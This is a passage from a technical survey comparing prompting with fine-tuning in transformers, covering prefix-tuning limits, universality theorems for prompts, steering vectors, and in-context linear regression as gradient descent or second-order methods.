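These tests confirm that the formulas are right and that the main practical difficulty is rounding. They don't test whether a prompt can become a lasting change to the weights, because Goldwaser and colleagues recomputed all the patches for every new token. Each set of patches requires the states from the prompted run, so by the time the patches are ready, the original model has already done the work needed to predict the next token. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore present their result as a description of the context's effect on each token, not as a faster way to run a model. They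 also warn that applying a token's patches to free generation goes wrong, because newly generated tokens bring their own attention values. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem by fitting a single static patch to the patches of many tokens. The static patch is no longer exact, but it can be stored.

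## Which shifts and weight changes a prompt can produce

The identities so far convert a prompt into a vector or weight change with the same effect. The converse question is whether some prompt could replace a given steering vector or fine-tuned model. Researchers have proved both that prompts have firm limits and that a prompt can make a transformer compute almost anything, using different assumptions about the model's weights and what a prompt may contain.

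### One attention head

At a single query token, one trained prefix vector can shift a head's output by any amount in any direction. The shift is λ(x)(c(x) − A(x)), where the vector's key determines the gate λ(x) and its value is c(x). For any key, setting the value to A(x) + δ/λ(x) therefore produces a shift of δ.

A second query token makes this harder, because a single prefix vector has one value v and moves every token's output part of the way toward v. Suppose two tokens have A(x) = (1,0) and A(x) = (0,1), and we want constant steering by (1,1). The lines from those two points in the direction (1,1) are parallel, so no v lies on both, and no single prefix vector gives the exact shift at both tokens. A value of (100,100) with a gate of 0.01 at both tokens comes close, giving shifts of (0.99, 1) and (1, 0.99). But if the text doubles in length and the new tokens get similar scores, the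 gate and the steering both roughly halve.

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) shows that a prefix can't change the ratio between a query token's attention weights on any two content tokens (tokens of the question or the reply), because it shrinks all of these weights by the same factor. If a token attends twice as much to one word as to another, it will still do so with any prefix added. Fine-tuning can change this ratio, because it can change the query and key matrices that produce the attention scores.

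This holds within one layer, for fixed inputs. With a single prefix vector, the destination v is fixed, but the direction from A(x) to v varies with the content. With several prefix vectors, the destination can vary too, since each query takes its own average of their values. Petrov and colleagues' further conclusion that a prefix can only bias the layer's output in a fixed direction is therefore slightly too strong. In the trained prefixes they examined, however, the split of attention among the prefix vectors hardly changed from one input to another, so those prefixes were closer to constant steering than the algebra requires.

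### Tasks that a prefix fails to learn

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. They trained one to sort ten digits in ascending order, and it reached 91% accuracy. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. They trained others on a mixture of four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each number, and adding two to each number.

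| Pretraining | New task | Prefix tuning | Changing weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting up (1 layer, 1 head) | Sorting down | 0% | 85% (all weights) |
| Four tasks (1 layer, 4 heads) | One of the same four | 90% to 98% | High, no figure given |
| Four tasks (40 layers, 4 heads) | Sorting up, then adding one | 93% | – |
| Four tasks (40 layers, 4 heads) | Counting how often each number occurs | 1% | – |
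| Four tasks (4 layers, 4 heads) | Counting how often each number occurs | 0% | 92% (rank-one LoRA on the MLPs) |

In the first row, the pretrained model attended to the smallest numbers first. Full fine-tuning reversed this pattern, but a prefix could not.

Petrov and colleagues base their account of why prefixes often work well in practice on the second row. Nothing in the four-task model's input indicated which task to do, so without a prefix it scored 22% to 25% on each. They suggest that its attention layer computes all four answers in parallel, in different parts of the residual stream, and that the shift from the prefix makes the MLP select one. In two randomly chosen dimensions, the layer's outputs clustered by task when there was a prefix, and showed no relation to the upcoming answer when there wasn't. That fits their account, but a more direct test would be to add the average shift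 without the prefix and check whether the model does the same task.

The last row is the fairest comparison, because the LoRA update and the 12-vector prefix had the same number of trained parameters. It also complicates the explanation, because LoRA on the MLPs leaves every query and key matrix unchanged and so can't alter the relative attention in the first layer either. It can affect attention only in later layers, by changing the states that reach them.

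A prefix can do that too. Ignoring the MLP, the residual stream and normalization, a token i leaves the first layer with the state (1 − λᵢ)tᵢ + λᵢv, where tᵢ is its output without the prefix. If the matrix H combines the next layer's query and key matrices, the score between tokens i and j becomes

(1−λᵢ)(1−λⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ + λᵢ(1−λⱼ) vᵀHtⱼ + (1−λᵢ)λⱼ tᵢᵀHv + λᵢλⱼ vᵀHv

The first term is the original score, scaled down. The second is larger for tokens j whose states match v, so it does change the relative attention among content tokens. A prefix still can't change H, which determines how well the content of i matches the content of j. Petrov and colleagues regard this as a remaining disadvantage of prefixes compared with fine-tuning.

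It is unclear how much these limits explain. Wang and colleagues, who developed PrefixMemory-Tuning, don't think a fixed attention pattern is the reason for prefix tuning's poor results. The experiments with deeper models also don't show whether no suitable prefix exists or gradient descent failed to find one.

### Transformers that a prompt can program

Four months later, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved a seemingly opposite result in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*. With suitable frozen weights, a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired. The word "Pretrained" in the title is misleading, because they choose the weights by hand.

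Their construction is the kernel regression described earlier, with the prefix as the dataset. To approximate a function f, choose points p₁, …, p_N spread over the sphere. The k-th prefix vector stores pₖ in its key and f(pₖ) in its value. The head's weights make the query token's score with itself so low that it gets no attention. The output is then

Σ exp(βx·pₖ)f(pₖ) / Σ exp(βx·pₖ)

Because all the points lie on a sphere, the head averages the values of f at points near x. A larger β narrows the neighborhood, and a larger N puts more points in it. The gate is one, so A(x) disappears from the output and the prefix determines everything except the query.

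The prefix may have to be extremely long. For a sphere of dimension m, with m at least 8, the sufficient length grows as the allowed error to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²). At m = 8, the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the length by about 10¹¹⁴. Petrov and colleagues say the bound may be loose. They compare it with the usual growth in the number of parameters when training the weights, where halving the error at m = 8 would multiply that number by 256.

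The construction for functions of a sequence of T tokens uses T + 2 attention layers. The first two pack the whole sequence into one number, and each remaining layer computes one output. The packing relies on exact real arithmetic. The i-th token enters the packed number with a factor of 3^(−(i−1)(m+1)). At m = 8, the factor for the hundredth token is about 10⁻⁴²⁵, which is smaller than any positive number that double precision can represent.

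Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that the weights need not be specially chosen. They draw the weights of a one-layer transformer at random, then solve linear equations for prompt vectors that make the attention scores match a Gaussian kernel. Adding a constant to the prompt's scores makes the query token's attention to itself negligible. The construction works for almost every random draw. For functions with bounded slope on an eight-dimensional surface, using 32 times as many prompt vectors halves the error bound, ignoring logarithmic factors. The vectors must also get longer as their number grows.

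*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a fixed transformer built to read the weights of a second, virtual neural network from its prompt. The tokens encode each weight matrix as a sum of products, each a column times a row, and the number of tokens is bounded by the sum of the matrices' ranks. The prompt specifies the virtual network's weights and leaves the transformer's own weights unchanged.

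Jerry Yao-Chieh Hu and colleagues have a similar result for algorithms in *In-context algorithm emulation in fixed-weight transformers*. As *DeepThink* (2026) describes it, one softmax-attention model approximately emulates any algorithm in a finite library when the prompt selects it. Before fixing the weights, the designer must choose the library, the accuracy and the number of algorithms that a prompt can chain together. The broadest theorem, in *Ask, and it shall be given*, is that one finite transformer can compute every computable function if it gets the right prompt for each.

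| Result | Frozen weights | Prompt | Length and precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petrov and colleagues | Chosen by hand | Trained prefix | Length grows as the error shrinks; exact real numbers |
| Hsu and Lai | Random | Trained input vectors | Length and vector norms grow as the error shrinks |
| *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* | Chosen by hand | Tokens encoding matrix factors | Length up to the sum of the ranks; factors from a given set |
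| Jerry Yao-Chieh Hu and colleagues | Chosen for a finite library | Encoded algorithm | Accuracy and chain length set in advance |
| *Ask, and it shall be given* | Chosen by hand | Encoded program | Depends on the function |

### Why both kinds of theorem hold

The 2023 limit concerns the relative attention among several content tokens. The 2024 single-head theorem has only one content token, so it has no relative attention to change, and the same is true of Hsu and Lai's random transformers. In the theorem for sequences, the hand-picked weights already do all the mixing between tokens, and the prefix supplies only the functions that the model applies to the results.

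The claims also differ in which models they cover. The universality theorems establish that some model, or most random models, can produce any function in a given class when given a suitable prompt. The limit applies to any existing model, and means that no prompt can produce certain changes to its attention layers. Petrov and colleagues (2023) give an extreme case in which an MLP layer has only zero weights and destroys all information about the input, so no prefix can restore it.

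Neither result settles what a prompt can do in a language model trained on real text. In 2024, Petrov and colleagues wrote that training is highly unlikely to produce their construction for sequences. They proposed instead that a prefix changes how the model processes single tokens, somewhat as fine-tuning only the MLPs would. The pretrained attention patterns would still move information between tokens. If so, a prefix could teach the model new tasks that need no new attention patterns.

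Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, derive limits on prompting from a model's training instead of its architecture. They treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor over its training tasks and a prompt as evidence. Evidence can make one of those tasks more probable, but it can't raise the probability of a task whose prior probability is zero. They conclude that overcoming some of these limits requires changing the weights.

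### From real tokens to arbitrary edits

Prompts made of real tokens give the least freedom. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are only ten one-token prompts, but there are ten billion ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question. So whatever the model's weights, one-token prompts can produce at most ten of these assignments.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on prompts whose length is at most polynomial in the answer's length. For some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers with such prompts. Deciding whether a suitable prompt exists for a given model and task is NP-complete, so finding one may be infeasible even when it exists.

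One theorem shows that if the prompt is long enough relative to the answer, the model gives that answer nearly the same probability for any two questions with the same length and last token. This is partly because a finite vocabulary limits the size of attention scores, so a sufficiently long prompt receives nearly all the attention. The last token still matters because it supplies the query. The theorem doesn't give the required length for a particular commercial model, and that length could exceed any practical prompt.

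For prompts much shorter than the answer, Yu and colleagues find that the average loss per token barely changes. The theorem compares losses on a fixed reply, whose opening words already reveal its tone. When the model writes its own reply, an instruction such as "Answer politely." can affect the opening words and, through them, the rest, so its effect on a long reply need not be small.

Trained input vectors, often called soft prompts, give more freedom than tokens because their entries can be any real numbers. If the model's weights are hand-picked, a single soft-prompt vector can select any of the ten billion assignments above. Petrov and colleagues tried each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens as the prompt and got 24,426 different completions. An incomplete search over single trained vectors found 46,812 different ten-token completions.

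Prefixes trained in every layer are even less constrained than soft prompts. With a causal mask, a soft prompt's keys and values are the same for every question, so saving them and using them as a prefix at the same positions gives exactly the same model. A soft prompt can replace a trained prefix in this way only if the model could compute the prefix's keys and values in all layers from some set of input vectors. Few prefixes meet this condition. In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, ten input vectors have 40,960 entries, while the keys and values of a ten-vector prefix have about 2.6 million. Without a causal mask, a soft prompt's keys and values can change with the question, so a fixed prefix can fail to reproduce them.

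The extra freedom is useful in practice. Li and Liang found in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) that performance dropped significantly when they trained only the input vectors. Performance improved with prefix length up to about 200 vectors for summarization and 10 for table-to-text generation, then fell slightly.

Even a prefix does not change the model's weights. In *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe methods like LoRA as maps from a small set of trained parameters into weight space, starting at the pretrained model. They classify prefix tuning as an extension of the network because it doesn't fit this description. The token-patches of the previous section do give a point in weight space, but a different one for each query token.

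Direct edits to activations give the most freedom, since one can add any vector at any token in any layer.

### Steered states that no text produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely puts a model in states that no text prompt can produce. There are only countably many text prompts, so they can produce only countably many points in the continuous space of states at a given layer. A prompt could reproduce a steered state only if that state landed exactly on one of these points.

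The proof is based on the squared distance between a steered state and an ordinary one, as a function of the model's weights. If the MLP uses a smooth function such as GELU, this distance is an analytic function, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. For weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, an exact match therefore has probability zero, and earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a finite amount of training doesn't change this. The result covers steering vectors that are random or computed as the difference between two averages. One can choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the states then almost surely differ at the next.

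Exact matching is so strict a requirement that adding a random vector of length 10⁻²⁰ would make a state unreachable, with no noticeable effect on the output. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether a prompt can come close to a steered state. Their proof also doesn't cover rounding. With 16-bit numbers, a state of 2,048 entries can take at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that at lengths above about 1,930 tokens, so some prompts must share a state, although it need not be a steered one.

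The experiments used three models with at most about a billion parameters. One method tried every vocabulary token at the first position to find one whose state matched the recorded state, then moved on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary states but failed at the first token for all steered ones. The state at that position depends on only one token, so the failure is only weak evidence about longer prompts in which the matching states come later.

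A second test placed up to 64 demonstrations of the steered behavior before a question. With more demonstrations, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct behaved more like the steered model, but its states moved further from the steered states. This suggests that demonstrations and steering work differently inside the model. But any long text before a question could increase the distance, and ruling that out would require a comparison with unrelated text.

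Different states can also produce the same text. When Mishra and colleagues put a steered reply in the prompt and told the Llama model to copy it, the model copied it word for word, but its states at those tokens still didn't match the steered ones. The theorem therefore doesn't support their broader claim that no real prompt produces the steered behavior.

It also does not apply to trained vectors, which can vary continuously. Mishra and colleagues tried prefixes of 1 to 15 trained vectors and could not reproduce the steered replies, but they describe these trials as preliminary.

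## Models built or trained to learn regression from a prompt

The exact identities hold for any weights, but the stronger claim that the context acts as a gradient step on the error in the prompt's task holds only for particular weights. Researchers have mostly tested this claim on linear regression, where the standard learning algorithms are well understood and their predictions are easy to compare with a model's.

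*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced the usual setup. Each prompt has its own hidden weight vector w, drawn at random. The prompt lists examples (x₁,y₁), …, (xₙ,yₙ) with yᵢ = w·xᵢ and ends with a new input x, for which the model has to predict w·x. Because w changes from prompt to prompt, the model can't store it during training and has to infer it from the examples.

### A layer that performs a gradient step

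In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues showed how to choose the weights of a linear attention layer so that it takes one step of gradient descent. Each example occupies one token, which holds the input and the label side by side as (xᵢ, yᵢ). The query token is (x, 0). Let u be the current estimate of w, and let the loss be the squared error

L(u) = ½ Σ (yᵢ − u·xᵢ)²

One gradient step from u = 0 with learning rate η gives u = ηΣyᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for x is ηΣyᵢ(xᵢ·x). This is linear attention with the inputs as keys and the labels as values. The key and query matrices therefore only need to pick out the input part of each token, and the value matrix picks out the label and multiplies it by −η. The layer then adds −ηΣyᵢ(xᵢ·x), the negative of the prediction, to the last entry of the query token.

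The minus sign makes it possible to stack layers. The same layer also changes each example's label from yⱼ to yⱼ − u·xⱼ, which is the part the estimate does not yet explain. A second layer with the same weights takes the next gradient step on these remaining errors. In the following example, the hidden vector is (2, −1), η is ½, and the correct answer for the query is 1.

| | Label of (1,0) | Label of (0,1) | Last entry of query (1,1) | Prediction |
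| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| After layer 3 | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.875 | 0.875 |

If a prompt lists inputs and labels as separate tokens, an earlier layer must copy each input into the token that holds its label. The later steps also need every example to attend to every other, which a causal mask prevents.

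Dherin and colleagues use nearly the same weights to connect the token-patch with this gradient. They put a single linear layer after the attention layer and show that the linear layer's patch is the gradient step on the squared error, multiplied by a matrix that depends on the query. For that query, the patched layer predicts exactly what it would predict after a real gradient step. The token-patches differ between queries, but the gradient is the same for all of them, so in this special case a single change to the regression weights would serve every query.

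### What training converges to

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single linear attention layers and found that their predictions mimicked one gradient step. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that training leads there. They assume Gaussian inputs with covariance Λ, infinitely many training prompts, infinitely small training steps and a suitable random starting point. If the training prompts have N examples and the test prompt has M, the trained layer predicts

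ŷ = xᵀΓ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ, where Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr(Λ)/N) I

The average of yᵢxᵢ is the gradient step from zero. Multiplying it by Γ⁻¹, called preconditioning, corrects for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) likewise proves that a preconditioned gradient step minimizes the training loss of a single linear layer, but Zhang and colleagues also show that training reaches such a minimum.

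If the inputs vary equally in all directions (Λ = I), the trained weights match the construction by von Oswald and colleagues except for the step size, which is 1/(1 + (d+1)/N) for inputs with d dimensions, or about 0.66 when d = 20 and N = 40. The layer therefore matches one step of gradient descent essentially perfectly, but one step solves the problem poorly. If the test prompt also has 40 examples, the formula implies that the layer's expected squared error is still 34% of the error from always guessing zero. Least squares would make no error, since 20 noiseless examples are enough to determine w.

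Γ is also fixed in the weights, so it doesn't adapt to the prompt. Suppose the model was trained on long prompts, and all the inputs in a long test prompt, including the query, were then doubled. The average of yᵢxᵢ would grow with the inputs but Γ would stay the same, so the prediction would be about four times too large. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single linear layer has this weakness even when the training prompts have varying covariances. In their experiments, larger softmax transformers did better, especially after training on varied inputs.

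*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves another convergence theorem, for a one-layer linear transformer trained to predict each next element of a sequence. If the distribution of the first element meets a certain condition, the model converges to performing one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem. It recovers the true distribution only under a stronger condition, so it can learn to do gradient descent without solving the task.

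For linear attention, the resemblance to gradient descent is also partly a consequence of the architecture. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) prove that every layer of a linear transformer holds a linear regression model of the data in the prompt, whatever the transformer's weights. Under some restrictions on the weights, each layer's update has the form of preconditioned gradient descent with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous steps. The trained weights set the step sizes and the preconditioning, which determine whether the procedure works well.

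### Algorithms that deeper models resemble

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with softmax attention and MLPs. Their main model had 16 layers, and its prompts contained 40 examples with eight-dimensional inputs. They gave the same prompts to the model and to several textbook algorithms, then measured the squared difference between the model's predictions and each algorithm's. They also fitted a weight vector to the model's predictions for many new inputs and compared it with each algorithm's weights.

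When the labels had no noise, the model's predictions agreed closely with those of ordinary least squares. The squared difference between them, divided by the number of dimensions, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. One gradient step, one pass of stochastic gradient descent and nearest-neighbor averaging all matched the model much less closely. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the shortest one, which least squares picks by convention.

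When the labels were noisy, the transformer's predictions best matched ridge regression, which penalizes long weight vectors. If the noise has variance σ² and the entries of w have variance τ², the optimal penalty is σ²/τ². This penalty gave the best match at every noise level Akyürek and colleagues tried. The model therefore behaves like a Bayesian predictor whose prior and noise level match those used to generate the training prompts, as one would expect of any sufficiently flexible model trained to minimize squared error on them.

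Depth changed the match:

| Layers | Closest algorithm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | One gradient step, though the fit was poor in absolute terms |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Ordinary least squares |

The poor fit in the first row shows how much the exact match depends on linear attention. The last row isn't enough to identify the algorithm, because running gradient descent for long enough and solving the equations directly both give the least-squares solution.

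To find out how the model makes its predictions, Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read intermediate quantities from its hidden states. For four-dimensional problems, the probes could read the vector Σyᵢxᵢ from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. This order fits both gradient descent and a direct solution. Two-layer probes did better than linear ones, so the model doesn't store these quantities in the simple form that the constructions use. Probes show only that the information is present, and the model may not use it to make predictions.

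### Gradient descent or a second-order method

The speed at which predictions improve from layer to layer says more about the algorithm than the final answer does. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used it to argue against gradient descent. Their main rival candidate is Iterative Newton, which builds up an estimate M of the inverse of S = Σxᵢxᵢᵀ and multiplies it by Σyᵢxᵢ. Each iteration replaces M by 2M − MSM. In one dimension, this squares the relative error, since

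1 − S(2M − MSM) = (1 − SM)²

Methods like Newton's are called second-order because they use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. With Newton's method, an error of 10% becomes 1%, then 0.01%, then 0.000001%. Gradient descent with a fixed step size multiplies the error by a constant factor at each step, so the error might go from 10% to 1% to 0.1%.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on 20-dimensional regression problems with up to 40 examples. They then froze the model and trained a new readout for each layer to make predictions from its hidden states. For each layer, they looked for the number of Newton iterations, and the number of gradient steps, whose errors had the highest cosine similarity with the layer's errors. From layer 3 to layer 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew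 exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

They repeated the test with inputs whose variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the others, with the directions chosen anew for each prompt. Gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge, because it needs a small step size to avoid overshooting in the steep directions and so makes slow progress in the flat ones. The transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, the same number as for evenly distributed inputs. A preconditioner stored in the weights, like Γ above, couldn't help, because the directions change with each prompt.

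This is good evidence against plain gradient descent, at one step per layer, in this model, but weaker evidence for Newton's method. Fu and colleagues found a similar linear match with BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, and claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They also prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can perform k Newton iterations, but their construction performs one iteration per layer and the trained model appeared to perform three, so the trained model must work differently.

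Vladymyrov and colleagues reply that GD++, a variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues found in deeper linear transformers, has the same speed. At each layer, GD++ takes a gradient step on the labels and also replaces each input x with (I − aS)x, where S is computed from the current inputs. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most.

Suppose S has eigenvalues between 0.9 and 1.1, and a = 1/3. Each eigenvalue s becomes s(1 − s/3)², so the new eigenvalues lie between 0.441 and 0.445. This reduces their spread from about 20% to less than 1%, so with a suitable step size the next gradient step removes more than 99% of the remaining error in every direction. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that the number of steps GD++ needs to reach a given accuracy grows as slowly as it does for Newton's method. They offer this as a plausible explanation of the results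 by Fu and colleagues, who added a footnote saying that it supports their own claim.

Both sides can be right, since GD++ takes gradient steps on inputs that it has already corrected for curvature. The dispute is then mostly about what to call gradient descent, but the curvature correction matters for the comparison with fine-tuning. People fine-tune models with first-order methods, and a transformer that makes as much progress in one layer as hundreds of gradient steps isn't following the same process.

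### Softmax, noise and nonlinear tasks

Most of the convergence theorems concern linear attention, but *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends the analysis to a softmax layer. If the prompts are long enough, training on linear regression brings the softmax layer's parameters as close as desired to those a linear layer would reach with infinitely long prompts. This is partly because, for Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance Λ, weighting the inputs by exp(q·x) moves their average to exactly Λq. The weighted average of the labels w·x is then w·Λq, which is linear in the query q. Softmax attention therefore gives the same output as linear attention for this task and an infinite prompt, although it is still kernel regression. This argument relies on Gaussian keys and linear labels, which natural text does not supply.

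Two papers study the simplest case, a regression with one input variable. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) concludes that training mainly teaches a linear-attention transformer to calculate the closed-form solution rather than to take gradient steps. But *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), a follow-up on masked attention, found this calculation mainly in models trained to output the least-squares estimate, with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, and it didn't fully explain even those models. The algorithm a model appears to learn can therefore depend on the training target and the penalty.

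Vladymyrov and colleagues made the task harder by giving each prompt its own noise level. A fixed ridge penalty is no longer optimal, so the model has to estimate the noise as well. Linear transformers trained on this task did better than GD++ and matched or beat many reasonable baselines, using a procedure that the researchers had not included in the comparison beforehand. Part of this procedure is to shrink the labels by an amount that depends on Σyᵢ², which tends to be larger when the labels are noisier. This approximates ridge regression, because for evenly distributed inputs the ridge weights are roughly the least-squares weights multiplied by n/(n + σ²).

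The same paper proves that, on the linear regression task, the label entries of a linear transformer can't approximate even the square of one input coordinate, however many layers it has. With enough examples, the cosine similarity between the label entries and the squared coordinate is at most 0.1 with high probability. Nonlinear tasks need an MLP or some other nonlinear part. In the account by von Oswald and colleagues, the MLP first transforms the inputs, and attention then performs gradient descent on a linear model of the transformed inputs. This gradient descent adjusts only the linear model, while fine-tuning could also change the transformation.

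Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that linear attention with ReLU layers can approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, where the labels are classes. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies multi-layer softmax transformers on the same task and describes them with a different, first-order method that rescales each gradient to a standard length.

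### Comparing token-patches with gradient updates

Dherin and colleagues tested whether token-patches resemble fine-tuning in a one-layer transformer trained on regression with two-dimensional inputs. They computed the token-patch at the query for the first i examples of a prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned the MLP matrix W on the same i examples, one at a time, with a learning rate tuned for the task. Both methods lowered the test loss similarly. The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the two kinds of update, which they describe as "highly aligned".

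Because a patch reproduces the prompted output exactly, the patched model has the same loss as the original model with the prompt. Any other exact patch would have given the same curve, so the comparison of losses shows only that prompting and fine-tuning both work on this task.

The cosine is more informative, but it depends partly on choosing the smallest patch. The inputs also have only two dimensions, so the task can vary in only a few ways, and updates for different prompts might be similar too. Showing that the alignment reflects the task in the prompt would require comparing each token-patch with fine-tuning updates for other values of w.

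Dherin and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that their updates follow a task-relevant objective. It supports that claim for one small model, but it doesn't show that the model computes a gradient, because a model that solved the equations directly would also have token-patches that lowered the loss.

### Attention and recurrent layers

In a second experiment, Dherin and colleagues replaced the attention layer with a recurrent layer of comparable size, which reads the examples in order and updates a fixed-size state. They trained this model on the same kind of task and used the norm of ΔWᵢ₊₁ − ΔWᵢ to measure how much the token-patch changed with each additional example. The changes stayed large and unstable with the recurrent layer, whereas they shrank smoothly toward zero with attention. Dherin and colleagues present this as an explanation of why recurrent networks are worse at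 in-context learning.

All the patches for a query have the same row, so the measured quantity simplifies to

‖W(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ)‖ / ‖A(x)‖

where aᵢ is the layer's output at the query after i examples. It measures how far one more example moves that output. Softmax attention is an average, and if all tokens get similar scores, the hundredth token moves the average only about 1% of the way toward its own value. The changes would shrink like this in an untrained layer too. A recurrent layer has no such built-in averaging.

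Gradient descent doesn't require shrinking changes either. In Dherin and colleagues' own construction with linear attention, every example adds a gradient computed at the starting weights, and these gradients don't shrink as the prompt gets longer. The experiment does show that the recurrent layer's output didn't settle, which is a bad sign in a task where more examples should make the answer more certain.

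Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, on the same regression prompts as their transformer. Its error was much higher than the transformer's, and its predictions didn't improve from layer to layer. When they tested it on inputs it had already seen in the prompt, it did better on recent examples than on old ones, as online gradient descent does. They suggest that the LSTM has to learn from one example at a time because its memory is limited, whereas a transformer can use attention to look back at all of them.

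### From regression to language models

The constructions prove that a few layers are enough to carry out useful learning algorithms. Large language models have many more layers, so they have this capacity too. The constructions do not show whether pretraining on text produces such algorithms. Akyürek and colleagues trained their models directly to learn from examples, on prompts that contained nothing else. A forum post, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, objects that von Oswald and colleagues describe their result as a finding about trained transformers in general, although they studied small models, usually with one layer, on toy tasks.

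Even in these toy tasks, the algorithm the model learned depended on its depth, the noise in the labels and the distribution of the inputs. A language model's training data differs from Gaussian regression prompts in the last two respects, so there is little reason to expect it to learn the same algorithm. An instruction such as "Answer politely." also has no labels, so it doesn't define a squared error for the model to reduce. We therefore can't infer from results about regression whether the instruction's token-patch resembles the update from fine-tuning on polite replies.

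## Comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning in pretrained language models

Researchers usually compare prompting with fine-tuning by putting demonstrations in the prompt of one copy of a pretrained language model and fine-tuning a second copy on the same demonstrations. They then compare the two copies' answers or hidden states on new questions.

### Early results from two GPT models

Dai and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning in 2022 to support their view of prompting as implicit fine-tuning, which they had derived for attention without the softmax. They tested GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six classification tasks: the sentiment of a text (SST2, SST5 and MR), whether a sentence is subjective (Subj), the topic of a news article (AGNews), and whether one statement follows from another (CB). The models are small by current standards, and the experiment matters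 today mainly because later work responded to it.

They made the fine-tuning resemble prompting as closely as they could. Since demonstrations reach a query token only as extra keys and values, the training changed only the matrices that produce them. The model saw each of up to 32 demonstrations once, in the same order and format as in the prompt. For each task, they tried seven random draws of demonstrations and kept the one that worked best as a prompt, then tried 36 learning rates and kept the best one for fine-tuning. On SST5, none of the 36 learning rates improved the smaller model, so they searched more finely until one did.

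Their first metric concerns answers. It takes the questions that the original model gets wrong without demonstrations and the fine-tuned model gets right, and counts how many of these the prompted model also gets right. On average, prompting recovered about 86% of fine-tuning's corrections in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. The smaller model's results were:

| Task | Accuracy without demonstrations | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Corrections recovered |
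| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2 | 70.5% | 73.9% | 92.7% | 91.8% |
| SST5 | 39.3% | 39.5% | 45.0% | 66.7% |
| MR | 65.9% | 73.0% | 89.0% | 97.1% |
| Subj | 72.6% | 77.8% | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| AGNews | 46.3% | 65.3% | 79.2% | 83.1% |
| CB | 37.5% | 55.4% | 57.1% | 87.5% |

On SST2, prompting raised accuracy by 22 points and fine-tuning by 3, so the two clearly weren't doing the same thing. The gap also inflates the metric, which is the share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also makes. The original model got 29.5% of the questions wrong and the prompted model only 7.3%, so prompting must have corrected at least 75% of the original errors. Even if prompting had nothing in common with fine-tuning, we would expect it to recover at least 75% of fine-tuning's corrections. The actual figure is higher, but that could just mean that both methods fix the easiest errors. The metric also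 ignores the many questions that only prompting got right.

The second metric compares the directions in which prompting and fine-tuning change the attention output. Dai and colleagues measured both changes at the last token in each layer, relative to the original model without demonstrations. Both are accumulated differences between separate runs, so neither is the context shift of the exact identities. The cosine between the two changes averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, while the cosine with random changes was about 0.

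In a space with 2,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so 0.19 is well above chance. The overlap is still small, since the angle is 79 degrees and projecting one change onto the other would capture only about 3.5% of its squared length.

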